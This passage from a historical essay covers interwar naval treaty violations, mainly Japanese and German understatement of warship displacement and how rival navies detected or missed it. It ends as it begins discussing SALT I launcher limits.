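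Low fuel can capsize more conventional ships too. The same case study describes three American destroyers that sank in a typhoon in December 1944 after their captains had kept the tanks empty so they could refuel. But Tomozuru had a smaller margin of stability to begin with, and the shipyard had known this.

An inquiry reported within three weeks of the accident. The navy then drew up a correction plan for each ship in the fleet and reconsidered every design under construction. The changes to the Chidori class show how much of its apparent advantage had come from neglecting stability. Navypedia records that the rebuilt boats had three smaller guns and two torpedo tubes. Workers removed more than 60 tons of armament and added 98 tons of ballast, which brought the boats to 600 tons. Their speed fell to 28 knots.

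### The Fourth Fleet incident

Eighteen months after Tomozuru capsized, a typhoon revealed a different weakness. On 26 September 1935 the Fourth Fleet was on manoeuvres about 250 miles off north-eastern Japan when huge waves tore the bows off two destroyers, Hatsuyuki and Yugiri, with 51 men inside the lost sections. The storm also smashed the bridge of another destroyer, damaged Ryujo's bridge and flooded its hangar. Every ship caught in the storm suffered damage.

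A ship in waves bends like a beam. When crests lift the bow and stern and leave the middle unsupported, the hull sags, which compresses the deck. Hideo Kobayashi explains in *The 4th Fleet incident* that shipbuilders everywhere tested their designs against a standard imaginary wave, as long as the ship and one-twentieth as high. In the typhoon, the waves were about one-tenth as high as they were long. A destroyer 120 metres long, designed for a 6-metre wave, would have met one of about 12 metres. The steeper wave raised the calculated stress by 45% amidships and 69% near the bow.

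Most ships had some spare strength toward the ends, where the standard wave bends the hull less. The designers of these destroyers had thinned the steel there to save weight, until the stress was about the same along the whole hull. The ships were also heavier than planned. As they pitched, the deck plates wrinkled, then cracked and gave way.

In July 1935 an officer who examined similar wrinkles on the destroyer Murakumo had already concluded that the class was seriously weak and advised the navy to reconsider sending these ships on the manoeuvres. His superior feared embarrassment and had only Murakumo reinforced.

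Kobayashi attributes the weak hulls partly to the naval treaties, which encouraged Japan to pack more fighting power into each ship. That is plausible, but the treaties' influence was less direct than it was for Tomozuru. The two destroyers' class had been in service for seven years, so its design predated the London treaty, and the Washington treaty had set no total for destroyers. Japan's smaller battleship allowance gave it a reason to want exceptional destroyers, but no counting rule required these hulls to be light. Shipbuilders outside Japan also relied on the same mistaken standard wave.

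A special committee worked for five months and reported in April 1936. Shipyards stripped the plating and decks from most of the smaller ships, strengthened the hulls and went back to rivets for the most important joints. The navy kept the causes and the repairs secret. It finished most of the work by the end of 1936, when the Washington and London limits expired, and the rest by the end of 1938. After its repairs, Ryujo displaced about 10,400 tons, roughly 30% more than Japan had planned when it set out to build a carrier that would not count toward the treaty limits.

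## False tonnage figures in Japan and Germany

Japan and Germany declared many ships, including Ryujo, at well below their real weight. The two countries had made different promises. Japan had signed the Washington and London treaties, so until the end of 1936 it had to observe their limits on cruisers and, under the London treaty, report each new cruiser's displacement.

Germany had signed neither. The Treaty of Versailles limited its largest ships to 10,000 tons until 18 June 1935, when Britain accepted a German fleet of up to 35% of British tonnage. In the text reproduced in the Battleship Bismarck Website's *Anglo-German Naval Agreement*, Germany also supported a maximum size for each category of ship. According to the International Maritime Museum Hamburg's *Battleship Bismarck sunk 80 years ago* (2021), the agreement committed Germany to the Washington limit of 35,000 tons for a battleship.

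A second Anglo-German agreement, signed on 17 July 1937, stated that limit explicitly. As summarised in the official record of the Nuremberg trials, it required each government to report its building programme every year, and the details of a large ship four months before laying the keel. It also had an escalator clause, which let a party exceed a limit, after giving notice, if another state had exceeded it or the party's own security required it. Germany could therefore have lawfully built a larger battleship by notifying Britain and giving one of these reasons.

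*Naval Agreement Ratified* (Press, 1937), a newspaper report, dates the agreement's entry into force to 4 November 1937. By then Germany had laid the keels of its four new battleships, Scharnhorst, Gneisenau, Bismarck and Tirpitz. The duty of advance notice came too late to cover those ships, but it covered the larger ones the German navy planned next.

### The Myoko and Takao classes

The Myoko class was Japan's first attempt at a 10,000-ton cruiser. Its designer, Hiraga Yuzuru, persuaded the naval staff to accept ten 200 mm guns (just under 8 inches) and no torpedoes, because he thought torpedoes inside the hull would endanger the ship. The design the navy approved in August 1923 came to exactly 10,000 tons standard, or 11,850 metric tons in the condition the navy used for trials, with about two-thirds of the fuel and supplies on board.

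Hiraga then went abroad for nine months, and the navy's torpedo branch persuaded the staff to put the torpedoes back. The staff also added two anti-aircraft guns. *The Myoko Class*, on the military history site Weapons and Warfare, reports that the staff expected its changes to add 500 metric tons. Since the approved design had no margin, the staff knew the ships would break the treaty limit.

Nachi, the first of the four to be ready, weighed 13,338 metric tons in trial condition, 1,488 more than the approved design. The staff's additions explain only about a third of the excess. *Historical Background*, an article on the wiki of the video game War Thunder that lists Lacroix and Wells's *Japanese Cruisers of the Pacific War* (1997) among its sources, puts the unplanned part at 985 tons and says Japanese sources do not fully account for it.

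Weapons and Warfare estimates the true standard displacement at about 11,250 tons, apparently by applying the 12% excess on trials to the standard figure. If all the extra weight was in the ship and none in its fuel, adding the full 1,488 metric tons (1,465 long tons) to the original 10,000 gives about 11,460. Another estimate is 10,980. These estimates put the ships roughly 10 to 15% over the limit.

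Most of the unplanned weight looks like a mistake, because it made the ships worse. They floated so deep that only about 1.8 metres of the armour belt stood above the water amidships, and 0.3 metres at its ends. But the navy must soon have known about the excess. It had to lighten the ships by about 1,000 tons to run their speed trials at 12,350 metric tons, the weight they should have had after the staff's changes. Even then, only two of the four beat their designed speed of 35.5 knots. In 1930 Japan nevertheless accepted a total tonnage for 8-inch cruisers that appears to include each of these ships at 10,000 tons.

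Refits between 1934 and 1936, while the London limits were in force, made the class heavier still. Myoko's trial displacement rose to 14,502 tons. If that figure is also metric and the growth was again in the ship itself, its standard displacement would have reached about 12,600 tons. The understatement would then be close to 3,000 tons, the largest that Hoffman found.

The four Takao-class cruisers used up the rest of Japan's allowance for 8-inch ships. The US Navy handbook *Atago Class* (Division of Naval Intelligence, 1942) lists them at 9,850 tons standard. *Nachi Class*, from the same series, gives the Myoko ships the same beam, the same number of 8-inch guns and a mean draught only an inch greater. Ships this similar are unlikely to have differed by well over 1,000 tons, so the true figure for the Takao class was probably above 11,000 tons too.

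### The Mogami class

Japan could build up to 50,955 tons of new cruisers by the end of 1936, all with guns no larger than 155 mm (6.1 inches). According to Navypedia's *MOGAMI light / heavy cruisers*, the naval staff decided it could best use this allowance by building four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, for a total of 50,900. The declared tonnage of the Mogami class thus began as a share of the quota rather than an estimate of the ships' weight.

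The staff then asked for more than the 10,000-ton cruisers had. It wanted fifteen 155 mm guns in five triple turrets, twelve torpedo tubes and a speed of 37 knots. The armour had to protect the magazines against 8-inch shells and the engines against 6.1-inch shells. The staff also wanted to be able to replace the triple turrets quickly with twin 8-inch turrets. Designers welded the hull to save weight, but the design still reached 9,500 tons during 1931.

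A note among Hiraga's papers, catalogued by the University of Tokyo as *6-6-27from八代 技術会議ニカカレル8500T L.C* (1931), shows that the navy still called its new light cruiser an "8500T" ship on 27 June 1931. The Kure yard laid Mogami's keel four months later, and Japan then had one month to report the ship's displacement. If the design had reached 9,500 tons by then, the declaration of 8,500 was false from the start.

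Japan could lawfully have declared each ship at its true 9,500 tons, which was below the limit of 10,000. But it wanted to build two 8,450-ton cruisers afterwards, and the false figure left room for both. At 9,500 tons each, the four ships would have used 38,000 tons of the allowance and left 12,955, enough for only one of the new cruisers.

In trials in 1935, Mogami's light hull proved too weak and bent out of shape in even slightly rough water. Repairs did not solve the problem, and that September the storm of the Fourth Fleet incident seriously damaged Mogami and its sister Mikuma. The navy stopped work on the other two ships, Suzuya and Kumano, and revised the design in the summer of 1936. Shipyards went back to rivets and strengthened the hulls, as they did on the fleet's smaller ships, and added large bulges for stability. Suzuya and Kumano entered service in 1937 at 11,200 tons and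 were two knots slower than planned.

Navypedia still gives Mogami and Mikuma a standard displacement of 8,500 tons as first built and a full-load displacement of 13,758 tons. The 5,258-ton difference is hard to explain, because fuel should account for most of it and the ships carried only about 2,300 tons of oil. For Suzuya, the difference is 2,681 tons. Subtracting that from Mogami's full-load displacement gives a standard displacement of about 11,080 tons, 30% more than Japan declared. On this rough estimate, the first two ships exceeded even the 10,000-ton limit before Japan strengthened them.

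The same calculation helps show how much of the hidden tonnage was planned and how much was accidental. About 1,000 of the roughly 2,600 hidden tons were in the design by the end of 1931. The remaining 1,600 or so came during detailed design and construction, and the navy then left them out of its figures.

In 1939 and 1940 the navy gave all four ships ten 8-inch guns each, which brought them to between 12,000 and 12,400 tons. The treaty limits had expired by then, so the new guns broke no rule. But Japan had prepared for the change while it was still bound by the London treaty, by using its light cruiser allowance to build hulls that could take heavy cruiser guns.

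### What Germany told Britain

In Germany the concealment started with an order from Hitler. In June 1934 Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, reported to him on two ships, D and E, which were officially to be 10,000-ton vessels like Deutschland. According to Raeder's note of the conversation, which is in the Nuremberg transcript on the history site PHDN, Hitler ordered the navy to speak only of "improved 10,000-ton ships" and not to mention a displacement of 25,000 to 26,000 tons or any speed above 26 knots.

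These two ships became Scharnhorst and Gneisenau. Raeder testified that Hitler wanted to avoid harming the negotiations with Britain. He also agreed that any foreign expert who saw the finished ships would know they were far above 10,000 tons. The 1935 agreement made the false 10,000-ton figure unnecessary. On 13 November 1935 the German naval attaché in London, Erwin Wassner, told the Admiralty that each ship would have a standard displacement of 26,000 tons. Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025), which cites the attaché's files, gives the dimensions he reported: 226 metres long at the waterline and 30 metres wide, with a draught of 7.5 metres at standard displacement.

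Two months later, on 14 January 1936, Wassner still gave the standard displacement of Admiral Graf Spee, the third ship of the Deutschland class, as 10,000 tons, more than 2,000 too few, according to Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German pocket battleship Admiral Graf Spee* (2025). The ship had been completed eight days earlier, so the navy could measure it and no longer had to rely on a designer's forecast.

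### The memorandum of 18 February 1938

The best evidence about the German battleships is an internal navy memorandum that prosecutors used at Nuremberg as document C-23. An English translation appears in Harvard Law School Library's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships*. It compares the true and notified figures for three designs:

| Design | Length and beam, metres | True displacement, tons | Notified displacement, tons | True draught, metres | Notified draught, metres |
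|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharnhorst | 226 × 30 | 31,300 | 26,000 | 8.55 | 7.50 |
| F (Bismarck) | 241 × 36 | 41,700 | 35,000 | 8.69 | 7.90 |
| H, option I | 254 × 41 | 56,200 | 46,850 | 9.60 | 8.40 |
| H, option II | 254 × 41 | 56,200 | 45,000 | 9.60 | 8.15 |
| H, option III | 254 × 41 | 56,200 | 43,000 | 9.60 | 7.85 |

Scharnhorst was 20% heavier than Germany had told Britain, and Bismarck 19%. In February 1938, before building had begun on any ship of the later H design, the navy was already choosing among three false weights for it, each with a matching false draught. No H ship was ever completed. The 46,850 tons of option I is almost exactly the design's real weight of 56,200 tons divided by 1.2. Whoever drew up the list seems to have understated the weight by the same proportion as for the earlier ships.

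The memorandum also records one naval office's advice not to announce more tonnage than Britain, the Soviet Union or Japan probably would, so that Germany would not be "held responsible for a race in armaments". All three tonnage options exceeded the 35,000 tons allowed by the 1937 agreement, so Germany would have had to invoke the escalator clause whichever it chose. It would also have declared a ship 9,350 to 13,200 tons lighter than the one it was building.

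### Testing the figures against a ship's dimensions

A rival could have checked the notified weight against the notified dimensions with the formula given earlier, here rearranged and in metric units:

C = displacement ÷ (length × beam × draught × 1.025).

C is again the share of a rectangular box that the underwater hull fills, and a cubic metre of sea water weighs 1.025 metric tons. Scharnhorst's notified displacement of 26,000 long tons is 26,416 metric tons. The box measures 226 × 30 × 7.5 metres, or 50,850 cubic metres, and would hold 52,121 metric tons of sea water, so C is 0.51. With the true displacement of 31,300 long tons and the true draught of 8.55 metres, C is 0.54.

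Neither value would have caused alarm, because fast warships have slender hulls. *Bismarck Technical Characteristics*, on the Battleship Bismarck Website, gives a calculated value of 0.55 for the finished Bismarck. The false weight passed the test because Germany had also falsified the draught. Reporting 26,000 tons with the true draught would have made C 0.44, which is suspiciously low for a battleship. The true weight with the false draught would have given 0.61, rather full for such a fast ship.

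Bismarck's figures show the same pattern, with C at 0.51 as notified and 0.55 in reality. For H, the three false pairs give between 0.52 and 0.53, compared with a true value of 0.56. The false draughts are also consistent with each other. From option I to option III, the weight falls by 3,850 tons and the draught by 0.55 metres, or 7,000 tons per metre. A hull with H's length and beam and Bismarck's proportions at the waterline would also rise by about a metre for every 7,000 tons removed. The navy had apparently calculated how high a lighter ship of the same shape would float.

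These results depend on assumptions about units and loading. Wassner's notification gave displacement in both long and metric tons and specified the draught at standard displacement, so the notified value for Scharnhorst does not depend on them. The memorandum is less explicit. If its "ts" meant metric tons, the true value of C would be 0.53 instead of 0.54. If its true draughts applied to a ship with some fuel on board, the true values of C at standard displacement would be somewhat higher. Neither change would make the notified figures look implausible.

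A false draught is harder to detect than a false length or beam. Anyone with a good photograph can estimate length and beam, but draught is below the water and changes with the fuel load. Battleship Bismarck Website gives the area of Bismarck's hull at the waterline as 5,740 square metres, so each extra metre of draught means about 5,900 metric tons of displacement. A full load of 7,900 metric tons of oil would therefore increase the draught by about 1.3 metres, more than the 0.79 metres by which Germany had understated it. An observer who saw Bismarck floating deeper than its notified draught could easily have attributed the difference to fuel.

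In September 1941, more than three months after the Royal Navy sank Bismarck, the British naval correspondent Francis McMurtrie still used the false draught of 26 feet (7.9 metres) in *German Navy* and concluded that the ship might have displaced as much as 40,000 tons.

Japan may have used the same method. *Mogami Class* (Division of Naval Intelligence, 1942) gives a mean draught of 14 feet 9 inches (4.5 metres), a metre less than Navypedia gives for the finished ship. With that draught, the handbook's length and beam, and the declared 8,500 tons, C is an ordinary 0.54. The comparison is weaker than the German one because Navypedia does not specify the loading, so fuel could explain part of the difference.

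### Raeder's defence at Nuremberg

Raeder testified about the battleships in May 1946, while on trial for charges that included preparing wars of aggression. He did not dispute that the figures in document C-23 broke the agreement with Britain. His lawyer, Walter Siemers, argued that the breach was technical and was not evidence of aggressive plans. *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*, on the Battleship Bismarck Website, reproduces most of the exchanges.

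Raeder's main explanation was that the ships had grown. He said that Germany could expect to have only a few battleships, so the navy wanted them as hard to sink as possible and divided the hulls into more watertight compartments, which took a great deal of extra steel. Wilhelm Süchting, a former director of the shipyard that built Bismarck, supported this in an affidavit. He added that the navy had made the armour heavier, and that the notified figures were the original design figures. Raeder pointed out that the greater draught was a nuisance to the navy itself, because the mouths of Germany's rivers were shallow.

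This is a plausible explanation for Scharnhorst's added weight. Raeder mentioned 25,000 to 26,000 tons in a note from June 1934, so the figure that Germany later gave Britain had been a genuine plan. The evidence for Bismarck conflicts. Süchting assumed that the original design was for 35,000 tons, whereas the International Maritime Museum Hamburg holds that the design specification already exceeded the limit and that the navy gambled on the escalator clause. In either case, the navy had a figure of 41,700 tons two and a half years before Bismarck entered service. Navypedia's *BISMARCK battleships* gives the same standard displacement for the finished ship.

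The extra weight counted towards standard displacement even if it was defensive. Standard displacement includes armour and bulkheads, and the Washington treaty's 3,000-ton allowance for protection applied only to old ships that a navy had kept. Bismarck's hidden tonnage raised its fighting power even if none of it went into guns, because the ship had additional protection as well as eight 15-inch guns and a speed of 30 knots.

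Raeder also agreed with Siemers that German designers lacked experience, since they had built no heavy warships for a long time. Designers elsewhere misjudged weights too, as they did with Pensacola and Nachi. Inexperience can explain why a ship missed its target weight, but not the report on Graf Spee after its completion or the three false weights for a ship that the navy had not yet begun.

The argument about total tonnage was stronger. Siemers calculated that Germany could have 183,750 tons of capital ships under the 1935 agreement. The three ships of the Deutschland class took up about 34,000, which left 149,750 for battleships. Two ships of 31,300 tons and two of 41,700 come to 146,000, so the four battleships fitted within the total even at their true weight. To reach this result, the defence had to correct its own figure for the Deutschland class from 30,000 to about 34,000 tons,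 which conceded that those three ships, declared by Germany at 10,000 tons each, were also overweight.

However, Germany's seven ships weighed 180,000 tons, only 3,750 tons less than its allowance of 183,750. That allowance was 35% of 525,000 tons, the ceiling that the Washington treaty had set for Britain. Germany had exceeded its share if the correct basis was instead Britain's actual fleet and that fleet weighed less than about 514,000 tons.

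The false figures also made the unused part of Germany's allowance look much larger. The seven ships' declared weights totaled 152,000 tons, which left 31,750 tons free, but at their true weights only 3,750 tons remained. Scharnhorst and Gneisenau would have been lawful at their true weight of 31,300 tons each, which is below the limit for a single battleship, but understating it hid 10,600 tons of the total Germany had already used.

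Siemers's last point was that Britain and Germany had raised the limit to 45,000 tons on 30 June 1938, which he thought settled the question of Bismarck's size. A ship of 41,700 tons was lawful after that date, but what Germany had told Britain was still false, and H would have exceeded the new limit by 11,200 tons.

In cross-examination the British prosecutor, Sir David Maxwell-Fyfe, accepted for the sake of argument that the ships had grown for defensive reasons and asked why Germany had not told Britain. Raeder replied, "I cannot tell you that today." Maxwell-Fyfe then pointed to the passage in the memorandum about an arms race and asked whether that was the reason. Raeder answered that it was "intended for a future date" and that the navy had not wanted to give the impression of increasing its ships' offensive power.

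That answer fits the passage, which is about the figures for H, but it also confirms that the understatement was a policy. The Tribunal's judgment, also on PHDN, found that Germany had falsified the displacement of its capital ships by 20%. Germany renounced the 1935 agreement and its duty to exchange building data in April 1939, fourteen months after the navy drew up the list of false figures. In the official note, reproduced in WW2DB's *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement*, Germany argued that such exchanges depended on "a relationship of open confidence" between Britain and Germany.

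## What rival navies detected and how they responded

Without a right of inspection, a navy that doubted a rival's declared tonnage had to rely on what it could see, overhear or read in the rival's publications. In Japan, the United States depended mainly on its naval attachés, the officers posted to its Tokyo embassy. *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* (Pyke, 2016) uses their reports to trace how Japan gradually shut the attachés out.

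### Visits, budgets and intercepted signals

Until 1931, Americans toured the naval base at Sasebo almost every year. Japanese officers answered technical questions and sometimes volunteered information, such as their trouble finding a paint that kept ships' bottoms clean. The next visit came five years later, after Japan had announced that it would leave the treaty system, and the attaché reported that he had learned nothing of value. In 1937 the yard refused to show its American visitors the dry docks or the slipways where it built ships.

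Even the open visits revealed little about tonnage. In 1929 the attaché saw Haguro, a Myoko-class cruiser, closely enough to correct American drawings of it. The class was some 10 to 15% over the treaty limit, but a ship's outline doesn't show its weight. In 1936 an attaché returned from a naval review aboard a Takao-class cruiser and noted only its very large superstructure.

The Americans also followed Japanese construction through the published naval budget. Japan later took advantage of this by budgeting part of the cost of its largest battleships as destroyers that did not exist.

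Radio interception gave better results. In 1936 American signals intelligence listened in on the speed trials of the modernised battleship Nagato. The US Navy had assumed the ship could make 23.5 knots, but it reached 25. The navy's General Board then raised the minimum speed for its new North Carolina class to 27 knots. It could do this without accusing Japan of anything or revealing its source, because no treaty limited a battleship's speed.

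American observers misjudged Japanese torpedoes, whose size and range the treaties did not limit. Japanese cruisers had carried 24-inch torpedoes since the early 1920s. In March 1937 instructors at Japan's main torpedo school told American visitors that anything larger than 21 inches would be too cumbersome for a destroyer, and the visitors believed them. US naval intelligence did not acknowledge the larger weapon until April 1943. Analysts who compared the two fleets by counting torpedo tubes also left out Japan's reloads, which usually doubled the supply. In terms of the earlier equation, they concentrated on N and badly underestimated k.

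### Gorizia in dry dock

An accident gave Britain a much closer look at the Italian cruiser Gorizia, one of the four ships of the Zara class. The Italian naval command wanted the class to have eight 8-inch guns, a speed of at least 32 knots and side armour 200 mm thick, but the designers found that this would not fit within the 10,000-ton limit. The command let them exceed the limit but told them to save weight where they could, so they thinned the armour to 150 mm and left out the torpedo tubes. The finished ships still had standard displacements of 11,326 to 11,712 tons, and Gorizia, the heaviest, was 17% over the limit.

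In August 1936 a tank of aviation fuel exploded aboard Gorizia just after the ship left Tangier on its way home from a visit to Germany. It put into Gibraltar on 25 August and entered a British dry dock for temporary repairs. Officials there examined the ship and concluded that it exceeded 10,000 tons. Britain made no formal complaint, and by 9 September Gorizia was ready to leave for Italy.

In a dry dock, an examiner can measure the part of the hull that is normally under water. Those measurements and the depth at which the ship floated in give its weight. If the area enclosed by Gorizia's waterline was the same share of its length times its beam as Bismarck's was, each metre of draught represented about 2,500 metric tons. The 1,712 tons above the limit would then have made the ship sit about 70 cm deeper. An examiner would also have to allow for fuel, since the tanks held up to 2,400 tons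 of oil, more than the excess.

The Admiralty's reasons for keeping quiet can only be inferred. The Washington treaty had only four months left. Italy had also refused to sign the new London treaty of March 1936, largely because of the quarrel over its invasion of Ethiopia, and accusing it of cheating was unlikely to change its mind.

Britain was also relaxed about another excess at the time. On 31 August Japan gave notice that it would keep more destroyers and submarines than its treaty totals allowed. Bingham, in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*, reported that the British were not very alarmed by the practical consequences of 15,598 extra tons of old submarines. They only asked the Japanese naval attaché to explain how Japan had reached its figures. Japan had declared this excess, so the cases are not quite alike, but the reaction suggests that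 Britain cared more about a breach's military effect than about the breach itself.

### Britain and the German figures

Germany's declared figure of 35,000 tons for Bismarck was hard to disprove. The false draught made the weight look plausible, and nobody outside Germany could observe the finished ship at sea before the war because it did not enter service until 1940.

Some people in Britain doubted that Germany was keeping to the limit, judging by the quotation in the title of Maiolo (1996), *'I Believe the Hun is Cheating'*, a study of the Admiralty's technical intelligence on the German navy between 1936 and 1939. Diplomats nevertheless proceeded as if it was. At a meeting in London on 1 March 1938, the French representative, Roger Cambon, asked Britain and the United States to preserve most of the 1936 treaty and counted Germany among the powers that had accepted its provisions. Eleven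 days earlier, an internal German navy memorandum had listed Bismarck at 41,700 tons.

A month later France announced that it would not exceed 35,000 tons unless another European power did so first, which Germany already had. Britain had five battleships of 35,000 tons with 14-inch guns under construction, according to the Auckland Star's *Britain's Reply* (1938). Each was nominally 6,700 tons lighter than Bismarck.

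Official tonnages stayed in use even for ships that had been at sea for years. *Allied and Enemy War Plans and Dispositions*, a chapter of Britain's official naval history, calls the Deutschland class "10,000-ton" ships in its summary of the war plans that the Admiralty approved in January 1939, although all three were heavier. The figure may be the historian's own shorthand, which would mean it was still in use after the war.

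### American estimates of the Mogami class

The Americans accepted Japan's figure of 8,500 tons for the Mogami class well into the war. The ships' early failures helped mislead them. Foreign observers knew of Mogami's troubled trials, and the popular naval writer Fletcher Pratt declared its welded hull impossible to fix. In 1940, contributors to the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings* were debating whether Japan had removed one turret or more to make the ships seaworthy. Pyke thinks the Americans would probably have judged the class correctly if the original design had been less flawed.

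Washington received one accurate report, in April 1940, when the attaché in Tokyo wrote that the ships now had ten 8-inch guns, that witnesses had seen two of the ships with the new armament, and that Japan had designed the class for this change from the start. The navy's Bureau of Ordnance rejected the report because it believed the hulls could not bear the weight of the new turrets. That objection was sensible for a ship of 8,500 tons, so the false tonnage helped to discredit true information about the guns. As late as 1941 William Puleston, a former head of US naval intelligence, published the old figures for both tonnage and guns.

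In June 1942 American aircraft photographed the burning wreck of Mikuma, one of the four Mogami-class cruisers, after the Battle of Midway. That October the Division of Naval Intelligence issued a handbook sheet that gave the class's displacement as 8,500 tons "official" and 14,000 tons "estimated", which is 65% higher. The estimate also exceeds the rebuilt ships' probable standard displacement of 12,000 to 12,400 tons, but it may include fuel, since the sheet doesn't specify the loading.

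The analysts do not seem to have revised the ship's dimensions to match. The length, beam and draught on the sheet suit a cruiser of 8,500 tons. A 14,000-ton hull would have to fill 88% of a box with those dimensions, making its shape closer to a barge's than a cruiser's. A hull of normal shape with the listed length and beam would need a draught of about 24 feet to weigh 14,000 tons, but the listed draught is less than 15 feet.

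### The 1938 inquiry to Japan

The London treaty of 1936 bound only Britain, France and the United States at first. It kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships and lowered the maximum gun calibre to 14 inches, but the maximum would return to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted the treaty by April 1937. Britain planned to ask Japan to accept the smaller gun and to do nothing that would "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground", according to a State Department telegram, but Japan did not accept.

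The treaty also had two escalator clauses. Article 25 applied if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the limits. Article 26 applied if a change of circumstances materially affected a party's national security.

By early 1938 there were rumours of 46,000-ton Japanese battleships. *Strong Cruisers*, a report in the New Zealand Herald, cites an American newspaper's claim that Japan had tested model hulls for ships of up to that size. On 5 February the three governments sent Japan parallel notes. The text in *Events Leading Up to World War II*, a chronology of the period, refers to "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building or planning ships above the limits. The three governments said they would have to treat the reports as authentic unless Japan gave explicit assurances to the contrary.

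Japan refused on 12 February, eight days before the deadline, as Time magazine noted. It argued that exchanging information would not produce fair disarmament without limits on the total size of each navy. *Details Refused*, in New Zealand's Evening Star, summarises its other objections. Japan had not signed the treaty, could not risk disclosing its plans when its navy was smaller than Britain's or America's, and saw no logic in treating its silence as evidence that it was building oversized ships.

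The last objection had some force, because a government that kept all its naval plans secret would often have refused to answer even when it had nothing unusual to hide. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an official thought it equally likely that Japan was or was not building oversized ships. The official was sure Japan would refuse to answer if it was building them, and saw a 60% chance that it would refuse if it was not. The refusal would then raise the probability of oversized ships only from 50% to 1 ÷ 1.6, or 62.5%.

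### Acting without proof

Britain still gave Japan a chance to avoid escalation. Johnson, in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, reported that the Japanese ambassador in London had asked, on his own initiative, what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. The Foreign Office wanted a statement that Japan had not built, was not building and did not currently intend to build ships outside the limits. It also wanted maximum tonnages and gun calibres, and a warning of any change, but it did not ask for inspection. British officials added privately that they "knew" the ambassador had reported the conversation to Tokyo. Johnson put "knew" in quotation marks, perhaps to hint that Britain was reading Japanese telegrams.

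A false assurance from Japan might have kept the 35,000-ton limit in place, as Germany's false figure for Bismarck had helped to do. In 1939, when the *New York Times* asked about "super-battleships", some Japanese officers were willing to deny in writing that Japan was building any, but the navy minister overruled them.

None of the three governments had proof that Japan was building battleships above 35,000 tons. Cambon told the London meeting that France had been unable to establish it with certainty. The US Navy wanted to use Article 25, which would lift the limits on ship size for the rest of the treaty's term. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* records that Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation at the London conference, objected. He thought the United States could not certify that Japan had authorised, built or acquired such ships, and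 preferred Article 26.

Secretary of State Hull took the same view in a telegram of 8 March, which President Roosevelt approved. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, wrote that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship above the limits. He argued that the threat to American security was Japan's refusal to provide information. This argument did not depend on what Japan was building, since the United States had to plan for large Japanese ships as long as it could not rule them out.

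Britain drew a stronger conclusion in public, stating in its note that Japan's refusal left no alternative but to regard the reports as substantially correct (summarised in *Navy Strength*, Waikato Times, 2 April 1938). The United States used similar terms in its own note, despite the doubts in Hull's telegram, and also claimed freedom to mount larger guns. Japan did not intend to reply, according to the Evening Post's *Japan Not Replying* (1938). For another six weeks Britain kept asking for a reassuring gesture, then sought money for two battleships of more than 35,000 tons with 16-inch guns.

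The three governments still had to agree on a new limit. Britain did not want to go above 42,500 tons, while Hull at first wanted no upper limit. They settled on 45,000 tons in a protocol. The State Department's *Protocol signed June 30, 1938* documents the negotiation. France signed too, although it had said in April that it would keep to the old limit for the time being.

### The size of Yamato

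Japan was building much larger ships, having laid down Yamato at Kure in 1937 and its sister ship, Musashi, at Nagasaki in 1938. Each displaced 64,000 tons, 83% above the old tonnage limit and 42% above the new one, and carried nine 18.1-inch guns. Japan was no longer bound by a naval treaty, so neither ship violated one.

Japan hid its Yamato-class battleships behind fences and curtains during construction, and at Nagasaki it built a two-storey warehouse to block the view from the American consulate. It understated the calibre of their guns by designating them as 40 cm (15.9-inch) weapons. A navy spokesman once denied that Japan was building ships "of 40,000 or 45,000 tons", which was literally true because the ships were larger.

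In January 1938 most of the naval attachés in Tokyo thought that Japan was building two battleships well above 35,000 tons with 16-inch guns. The American attaché doubted that the ships were much over 35,000 tons but reported the majority view. A year later a British assistant attaché saw welding lights through the screens at Nagasaki and used them to estimate that the hull was more than 720 feet long; it was 839 feet. By October 1939 the American estimate had risen to between 40,000 and 43,000 tons, with twelve 16-inch guns, an armament that American designers favoured for their own ships.

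US intelligence on the Yamato-class battleships improved unevenly during the war. According to a passage of the US official history quoted on NavWeaps, intelligence officers with the Pacific commands had a good idea of the ships' size by early 1944, which a prisoner confirmed that September. Yet Pyke found that in December 1944 the Office of Naval Intelligence in Washington still listed Yamato at 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns.

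The mistake had little effect in battle, because Yamato and Musashi were mostly idle during the war's decisive years and aircraft sank them both. The US Navy planned the Montana class, which could have fought them on equal terms, but it repeatedly diverted the steel to aircraft carriers and cancelled the ships in 1943.

American intelligence also identified Japanese cruisers that did not exist. Several supposedly reliable reports described ships of about 17,000 tons with 11-inch guns, and one British report included a sketch. According to Pyke, the United States ordered six large cruisers of the Alaska class to counter them. After Japanese intelligence learned of the Alaska class, Japan's naval staff ordered large cruisers in response, but Japan never laid any down.

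## SALT I: counting launchers instead of warheads

Japan had been able to hide the size of its battleships with fences and curtains, but by the early 1970s American and Soviet satellites could photograph missile fields and submarine yards, so each country could count the other's weapons without its cooperation. On 26 May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of ICBM and SLBM launchers for five years.

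The United States had a strong reason to want a freeze. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the Soviet ICBM force grew by about 200 a year during the talks, from around 1,000 to around 1,500. The White House's *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) acknowledge that the United States had no plans to add land-based launchers of its own.

American planners first considered limiting the missiles themselves, but by about 1966 they had switched to launchers, which were easier to monitor because silos stay in place, while spare missiles can be kept in a shed. Sidney Graybeal, a former CIA missile analyst who worked on the negotiations, described the change in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The agreement also barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring or impeding it through deliberate concealment.

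### The ceilings and the gaps

The text and protocol, in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, produced these limits:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers in 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes before any replacement | 656 | 740 |
| Maximum submarine tubes | 710 | 950 |
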